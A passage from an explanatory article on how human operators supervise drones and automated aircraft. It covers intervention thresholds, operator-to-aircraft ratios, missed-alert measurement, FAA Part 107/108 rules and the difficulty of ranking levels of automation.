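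The strength of the disturbance significantly affected whether people intervened, but reaction times did not differ notably. The researchers conclude that people intervene when the risk they perceive passes an implicit threshold.

Such a threshold can be sensible. Let p be the chance that the aircraft will crash if nobody intervenes, C the cost of a crash and L the cost of an emergency landing that prevents it. Landing is worthwhile when

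p · C > L, or p > L / C

If a crash costs 50 times as much as a landing, the operator should intervene once the chance of a crash exceeds 2%. Below that, it is better to leave the aircraft alone, even though it will occasionally crash.

An operator who fails to intervene is therefore not necessarily complacent. They may have seen the disturbance and decided to wait because their threshold for intervening is high, whereas a complacent operator doesn't look often enough to judge the risk. The participants' task was to watch the system, so the experiment mainly tested the decision to intervene, but a supervisor of ten aircraft must first notice which one is in trouble.

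The reaction times cover only people who intervened, so the average would exclude anyone who watched a serious disturbance and did nothing. The experiment also did not measure a failure-detection rate for faults without visible signs. The same method could measure one if researchers gave participants several systems to watch and disturbed one of them without warning.

### Ratios in service and the rules behind them

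One-to-many supervision has gone furthest in drone delivery. Wing's pilots supervised simulated shifts for Oregon State University in which the average number of aircraft in the air was as high as 76, compared with four in most of the laboratory experiments. Wilson and colleagues write that the Army is working towards one operator controlling several drones at once, but their own participants handled only the camera of one drone.

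The ratio of operators to aircraft does not show how closely anyone is watching. At 1:20, an operator who only watched the aircraft and divided the time equally could give each one three minutes an hour. That may be plenty if the aircraft report their own faults and land safely without help, but it would be far too little if the operator had to spot a fault within 30 seconds.

Public figures on missed alerts are as hard to find as figures on failures. A count of interventions would not be enough, because it omits times when an operator should have intervened and didn't. Suppose two companies each report 50 interventions in 100,000 flights. If aircraft needed help 50 times at one company and 80 times at the other, operators at the first missed no cases and those at the second missed 30, or 37.5%. To find those cases, a company would have to search its flight logs for problems that no one acted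 on.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a waiver for one person to act as remote pilot of several small drones at once under its general rules, Part 107. In August 2025, the agency proposed a separate framework, Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, in which the operator cannot see the aircraft directly. Until such a framework takes effect, companies need individual approval to have one person supervise many aircraft on these flights.

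It is also hard to find a regulator that has publicly derived an operator-to-aircraft ratio from complacency experiments. The FAA has paid for reviews of the research, including ASSURE's. Such research can help the agency decide what training or displays to require, but it gives little basis for choosing a limit of 1:10 over 1:20, because no experiment has measured over-acceptance or missed silent failures across that range with trained operators.

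Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 FAA working group report on crewed aircraft that shows another difficulty in turning this research into rules. Several airlines had first based their policies for using automatic flight systems on a simple ladder of automation levels. In practice, they found that pilots select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions separately and in different combinations, which don't fit on one ladder. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

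Skraaning and Jamieson had the same problem in the laboratory. In reanalysing a 1998 nuclear experiment, they tried to confirm its experts' ranking of six scenarios by level of automation. They built indexes by counting automatic actions, adding up their durations, and subtracting operators' manual work. The results differed so much that, according to Jamieson and Skraaning, almost any ranking was possible. A regulator who set a higher ratio for "more automated" fleets would have to decide which of these to count.

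Regulators can also rely less on the operator's vigilance. With an automatic parachute like Zipline's, the limit on the number of aircraft depends less on how quickly the supervisor notices a problem and more on how much other work each aircraft creates. But the parachute protects people only against problems that the drone detects. If the drone doesn't detect that a position reading is wrong, a person or another system still has to notice the error.
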